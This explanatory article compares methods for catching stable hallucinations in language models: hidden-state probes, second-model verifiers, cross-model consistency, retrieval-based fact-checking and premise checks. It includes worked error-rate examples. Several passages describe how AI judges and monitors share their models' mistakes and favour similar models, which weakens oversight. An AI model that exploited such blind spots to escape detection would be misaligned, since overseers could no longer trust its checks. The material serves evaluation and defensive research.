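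When a question rests on a false premise, researchers can probe the model for signs that the question has no answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Slobodkin and colleagues, which found signs that models represent a question as unanswerable even while they make up an answer. Wagner trained a probe on SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions, then applied it to the Reddit questions from the confidence test. Its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.70 across five models, close to the 0.69 to 0.73 of probes trained on the Reddit questions. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave an AUROC of 0.43 to 0.67.

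The probe's score transferred well, but an AUROC of 0.70 is low for practical use. About a quarter of the questions in the original Reddit data had a false premise, which would mean 250 in a set of 1,000. If the scores for questions with and without false premises follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC that caught 200 of those 250 would also flag about 400 of the other 750. Wagner's questions also came from people who were sincerely mistaken, unlike the Baroque prompt, which was deliberate nonsense. None of these studies tested a probe on nonsensical prompts that produce the same fabrication on every run.

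## Can other models, outside sources or a check of the prompt catch stable errors?

If a model has learned a false answer as firmly as a true one, its hidden states may do little to help a detector tell them apart. A developer can then consult another model or check the answer's claims against an outside source. The developer can also check the prompt's assumptions before the model answers.

### A second model that reads the answer

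Tan and colleagues improved their probe's scores on stable errors by adding a second model, which they call the verifier. The procedure has four steps:

1. The first model answers the question.
2. The software feeds the question and the answer to the verifier, which processes the text without writing anything.
3. One probe scores the first model's hidden state, and a separately trained probe scores the verifier's.
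4. The software combines the two scores as (1 − λ) × first + λ × second. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers chose the value that worked best on a separate set of labelled answers.

The table gives the average AUROC over the four models and two question sets in their test.

| Probe trained on | Type of error | First model only | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question set | Stable | 0.81 | 0.86 |
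| Same question set | Unstable | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Other question set | Stable | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Other question set | Unstable | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The verifier helped most with stable errors on a new subject, where the original probe was weakest. It adds little computation because it processes each answer only once. However, the method needs labelled answers for training and access to the hidden states of both models.

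A developer may be able to do without the first model's hidden states. Tan and colleagues tried four verifiers on Qwen2.5 7B's stable errors in science questions, where the model's own probe scored 0.825:

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

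On their own, the two large verifiers did better than the probe on the model that wrote the answers. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best λ was 1, which means the combined score used only the verifier. An open model could therefore check answers from a commercial model that returns only text.

These results also suggest that much of the gain from a large verifier comes from its greater knowledge, so a user who can run the 70-billion-parameter model might do better to ask it the question directly. The results with small verifiers are better evidence that a second model helps even when it knows no more than the first, but those verifiers added only 0.01 to 0.02, and the paper gives no margin of error.

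### Comparing answers from several models

Other methods compare only text. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) measures how much one model's answers agree with each other and with a second model's answers. Combining the two measures improved detection even when the second model was weaker than the first.

The paper also proposes a cheaper version, which consults the second model only when the first model's agreement with itself falls in a middle range. A stable error has the highest possible agreement, so it would never reach the second model. To catch stable errors, a developer would instead need to consult the second model when the first model's answers are unanimous. That would save much less money if most answers are unanimous, as 81% of the results were in Arana and colleagues' test.

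*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) presents FINCH-ZK, a system developed at Amazon that compares answers sentence by sentence. It rewords the prompt in several ways and collects answers from different models. A judge model compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer, scoring 0 for support, 1 for contradiction and 0.5 if the comparison is inconclusive. The sentence's score is a weighted average of these values.

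In the paper's example, a biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport said he received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley. FINCH-ZK flagged that sentence because his doctorate came from Brandeis University, and it passed the other ten sentences.

Goel, Schwartz and Qi tested the system on FELM, a set of 847 questions and answers in which people had labelled the errors. It caught 53% of the flawed responses and wrongly flagged about 5% of the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on flawed responses and its accuracy on sound ones, was 74.0%.

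The extra models contributed little to this result. When every sample came from Claude Sonnet 4, balanced accuracy was 72.1% for whole responses and 69.8% for single sentences, the latter the same as with several models. Changing the judge model made a much larger difference, raising balanced accuracy for whole responses to between 81.7% and 82.9%. But FELM does not separate stable errors from unstable ones, so the extra models could help more with stable errors than these averages show.

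With ten samples, checking an answer with this method cost 36 times as much as generating it, and the cheapest version cost 8 times as much. Repeated sampling and judging account for most of the 36-fold cost, since SelfCheckGPT with ten samples cost 29 times as much as generating the answer.

### Different models, same mistakes

All these methods fail when the second model makes the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by random choice. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by random choice.

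Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A developer who replaces two models with more accurate ones will see fewer errors, but the second model may therefore catch a smaller share of the first one's mistakes.

The agreement can be even higher in a specialized field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

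Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a detector that flagged an answer whenever any other model gave a different one would have caught almost every error. It would also have flagged every right answer that even one model missed, which would probably make it useless.

Kim and colleagues' figures aren't directly comparable with Tan and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's stable errors. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and their models had few wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues used free-form answers and included questions that Llama got right.

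The relevant figure for a detector is the share of all the first model's stable errors that the second model repeats. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions where those errors occur, and gives the first model's wrong answer on 60% of that half, it repeats 30% of the errors.

To see how this share affects a user, take the earlier example of a model with 630 stable right answers and 180 stable wrong ones. Suppose that the user accepts a stable answer only if a second model agrees, and that the second model agrees with 90% of the right answers. The user then accepts 567 right answers, along with some wrong ones:

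| Stable errors that the second model repeats | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 3.1% |
| 30% | 54 | 8.7% |
| 60% | 108 | 16.0% |
| 90% | 162 | 22.2% |

Without a second model, 22.2% of the stable answers are wrong. In the last row, the second model agrees with wrong answers as often as with right ones, so its agreement doesn't help tell them apart. Keeping only the answers it agrees with loses 63 right answers and leaves the error rate at 22.2%.

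Asking the second model to grade an answer, instead of writing its own, does not remove the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judge models grade free-form answers from 39 models without an answer key. They measured the similarity of two models as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

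where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Judges gave higher grades to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B graded 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice versions, by 51% to 41%.

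Adding a second judge may not help much either. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades, in which a second judge reviews some of the first judge's verdicts. The cascades brought limited gains on logical errors and failures to follow instructions, where the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The judges were also often confident in their wrong verdicts on these errors, so a cascade that sends the second judge only doubtful verdicts would miss many of the wrong ones.

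Choosing a second model that differs from the first should help somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. After adjusting for the mix of characters in each text, they used the remaining difference to predict which models would share wrong answers on ten other benchmarks.

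On a chance-corrected scale similar to the one above, agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity of meaning, measured with embeddings, made almost no difference by itself. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, so a developer should measure this overlap on questions with known answers before relying on a second model.

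### Checking claims against a source

Claim-by-claim fact-checking software splits an answer into separate claims, searches reference texts for passages on each one, and uses a language model to judge whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither. If all ten runs of a model give KRAS G12D as the target of sotorasib, one passage from the drug's label is enough to contradict it. The check ignores whether the runs agree, so a stable error is not inherently harder to catch than an unstable one.

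In FELM, GPT-4 caught 39% of the flawed responses when it judged them directly and 51% when it also had text retrieved from reference sources. False alarms rose slightly, from about 12% of sound responses to 14%, and balanced accuracy rose from 63.8% to 68.5%. GPT-4 caught 46% when it reasoned step by step without sources, so part of the improvement may not have required retrieval.

Those results date from 2023, and a current model with a good search tool would probably do better. FINCH-ZK reached a higher balanced accuracy of 74.0%, but it used newer models than GPT-4, so the difference does not show that comparing models works better than consulting sources.

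In their 2025 survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman conclude that retrieval-based detection works well on factual errors but depends heavily on the quality of the source. A popular misconception may appear in the source as well as in the training data. For example, a search for the first woman to refuse to give up her bus seat might return many pages about Rosa Parks and none about Claudette Colvin, and the fact-checker would then confirm the stable error.

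### When retrieval changes with the wording

Developers also use retrieval before a model answers, adding relevant passages to the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues tested how this affects stable errors, using two sets of factual questions built from Wikipedia. They reworded each question in ten ways and retrieved Wikipedia passages for each version with a word-matching search. As in their other experiments, the models chose from fixed options.

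With retrieval, many more answers became stably right, but some stable errors became unstable, and a smaller number of unstable answers became stable errors. Unstable answers were also much more likely to come from questions whose different wordings had retrieved different documents. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the retrieval step introduced inconsistency.

They treat this as a drawback, and it is one for a user who asks only once, since the answer may depend on a trivial choice of words. But a consistency-based detector benefits when an error becomes unstable, because it could detect the disagreement by rewording the question and repeating the search each time. It would lose that advantage if it retrieved passages once and reused them for every run.

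The test has two limitations. The questions and the retrieved passages were both based on Wikipedia, so it probably contained most of the answers. Ganesh and colleagues also didn't check that the automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning, and a question whose meaning had changed could legitimately retrieve a different document.

### Claims with no source

When a search finds no support for a claim, the claim may be false, it may be true but missing from the source, or the search may have missed the right passage. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date could still be right even though the reference text does not mention it.

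A failed search should count more against a claim when the source covers the subject well. Suppose 800 of 1,000 claims are true and the search wrongly finds support for 5% of the false ones.

| Subject | True claims with support | True claims without support | False claims without support | Share of unsupported claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 90% | 80 | 190 | 70% |
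| Obscure | 40% | 480 | 190 | 28% |

On the obscure subject, most unsupported claims are true, so deleting them all would remove 480 true claims along with 190 false ones. The check is weakest on obscure subjects, where users may need it most because models have the least training text about them.

The alternative is to flag only claims that a source contradicts, but this misses many invented claims, because few people write articles denying the existence of something nobody else has proposed. For example, an encyclopedia has no entry stating that there was no Treaty of Velmark, so a checker that requires a contradiction would pass every detail of the treaty. FINCH-ZK has a similar weakness because it labels a response as non-factual only if it finds a contradiction.

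### Checking the premise

A premise check examines the question before the model answers it. The software asks a language model to list what the question assumes, verifies each assumption separately, and lets the model answer only if they all hold. If one fails, the user receives a correction. For Halperin's Baroque prompt, the list would include these assumptions:

- Quantum chromodynamics is a real theory.
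- Baroque composers used figured bass.
- The theory influenced 18th-century harmony.

Only the last is false. A check that confirmed only that each named thing exists would pass the prompt, so the list must also include the connections between those things.

Assumptions in a prompt are worth verifying separately because models can often identify a false statement when asked about it directly but fail to challenge it in an ordinary request. *Pushback in a Haystack* confirms this in several languages. It also found that models pushed back less on a false statement attributed to a textbook than on one attributed to a friend. A premise check should therefore remove such attributions before verifying the statement.

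In Jung and Gonen's tests with invented terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of made-up meanings would have fallen from 35.0% to at most 2.8% if it had explained only the terms that it accepted as real when asked directly. The same check would have helped Gemma 3 12B much less, because it accepted a third of the terms when asked directly.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) provides less direct evidence. It tested models on questions that depend on two facts and also asked about each fact separately. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both separate questions correctly, it still got the combined question wrong 19.0% of the time at low reasoning effort and 2.6% at high effort. These cases made up 61% of its errors at low effort and 36% at high effort. Checking facts one at a time could reduce such errors, but it would probably help less with a model that already reasons at length.

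False premises that sound plausible are harder to detect than invented terms. Wagner asked models directly about such premises. Even the best model would have to reject about 59% of the questions without a false premise to catch 80% of those with one, again assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Stronger models may do much better.

Questions with true but unusual premises are especially at risk of being wrongly rejected. For example, the United States Army really did test camels in the 1850s, but a model that knows little about the subject could reject a question about why it did so because the premise sounds absurd. The most cautious models in Jung and Gonen's test showed a similar tendency with real names.

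When false premises are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most rejections wrong. Suppose a check catches 90% of false premises and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. If 20 of 1,000 questions have a false premise, it correctly rejects 18 questions and wrongly rejects 49, so 73% of its rejections are mistakes. If 250 have a false premise, as in the original Reddit data, only about 14% are mistakes. Where false premises are rare, it would be better to show the user the doubtful assumption and answer the question than to refuse.

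A premise check is also limited by the knowledge of whatever verifies the assumptions. If someone asks why Rosa Parks was the first to refuse to give up her seat, a model with the misconception that she was the first will confirm the premise and then explain it. Verifying the assumption with a different model or an outside source would help, within the limits of those methods.

### Halperin's filter for low-scoring prompts

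Halperin proposes a more limited check, a filter that sorts prompts into trivial, complex and nonsensical. He would apply it only when the answers have low instability and low exploration.

Restricting the filter to those prompts saves at most one more call to a model, because in his experiments GPT-4o had already written 40 answers by the time the scores were available. Checking the premise first would save more, because a prompt that failed the check would not need any of the 40 answers.

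Because of the restriction, the filter also misses a nonsensical prompt if its answers vary or introduce many new topics, which could happen if the model fabricates something new on each run. The category "complex" includes many sound questions, so the filter would flag a correct and stable answer to a difficult question as a suspected hallucination. A premise check instead identifies a specific assumption that the user can look up.

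### One fabrication and three checks

Suppose a model gives the same answer to the Baroque prompt in all ten runs. It explains figured bass correctly, then claims that a musician named Matthias Orlen published a theory of "confinement" in 1737, based on quantum chromodynamics, to explain why dissonant notes must resolve. A consistency-based detector would not flag this answer. The table shows how the other checks would probably treat each claim.

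| Claim | Second model | Outside source | Premise check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figured bass showed keyboard players which chords to play (true) | Agrees | Supports it | Passes it |
| Orlen published his theory in 1737 (invented) | Probably disagrees | Has no information | Does not examine it |
| Quantum chromodynamics influenced the theory (impossible) | Depends on whether it accepts the premise | Contradicts it if the checker compares dates | Catches it |

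The result from a second model depends on which model the developer chooses. Judging by their BullshitBench results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would probably reject the connection, while GPT-4o-mini probably wouldn't. A model that accepted the connection would probably invent a different musician, which would expose Orlen as invented but leave the supposed influence of quantum chromodynamics unchallenged. It could also invent the same details, as five models did with 104 software packages, though a full name and a year leave more room for variation than a package name.

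A fact-checker that searches for the exact claim about quantum chromodynamics would probably find no source that supports or contradicts it. To catch the error, it must break the claim down further, find that physicists developed the theory in the 1970s, and compare that date with 1737. The premise check must make the same comparison, but can do so before the model writes anything.

The premise check would miss the error if the user's question had no false premise, such as who first explained why dissonant notes in Baroque music resolve. If the model named Orlen on every run, only a second model or an outside source could cast doubt on the answer. The outside source would have no record of Orlen, but on such an obscure point of music history, that would be weak evidence that the model invented him.
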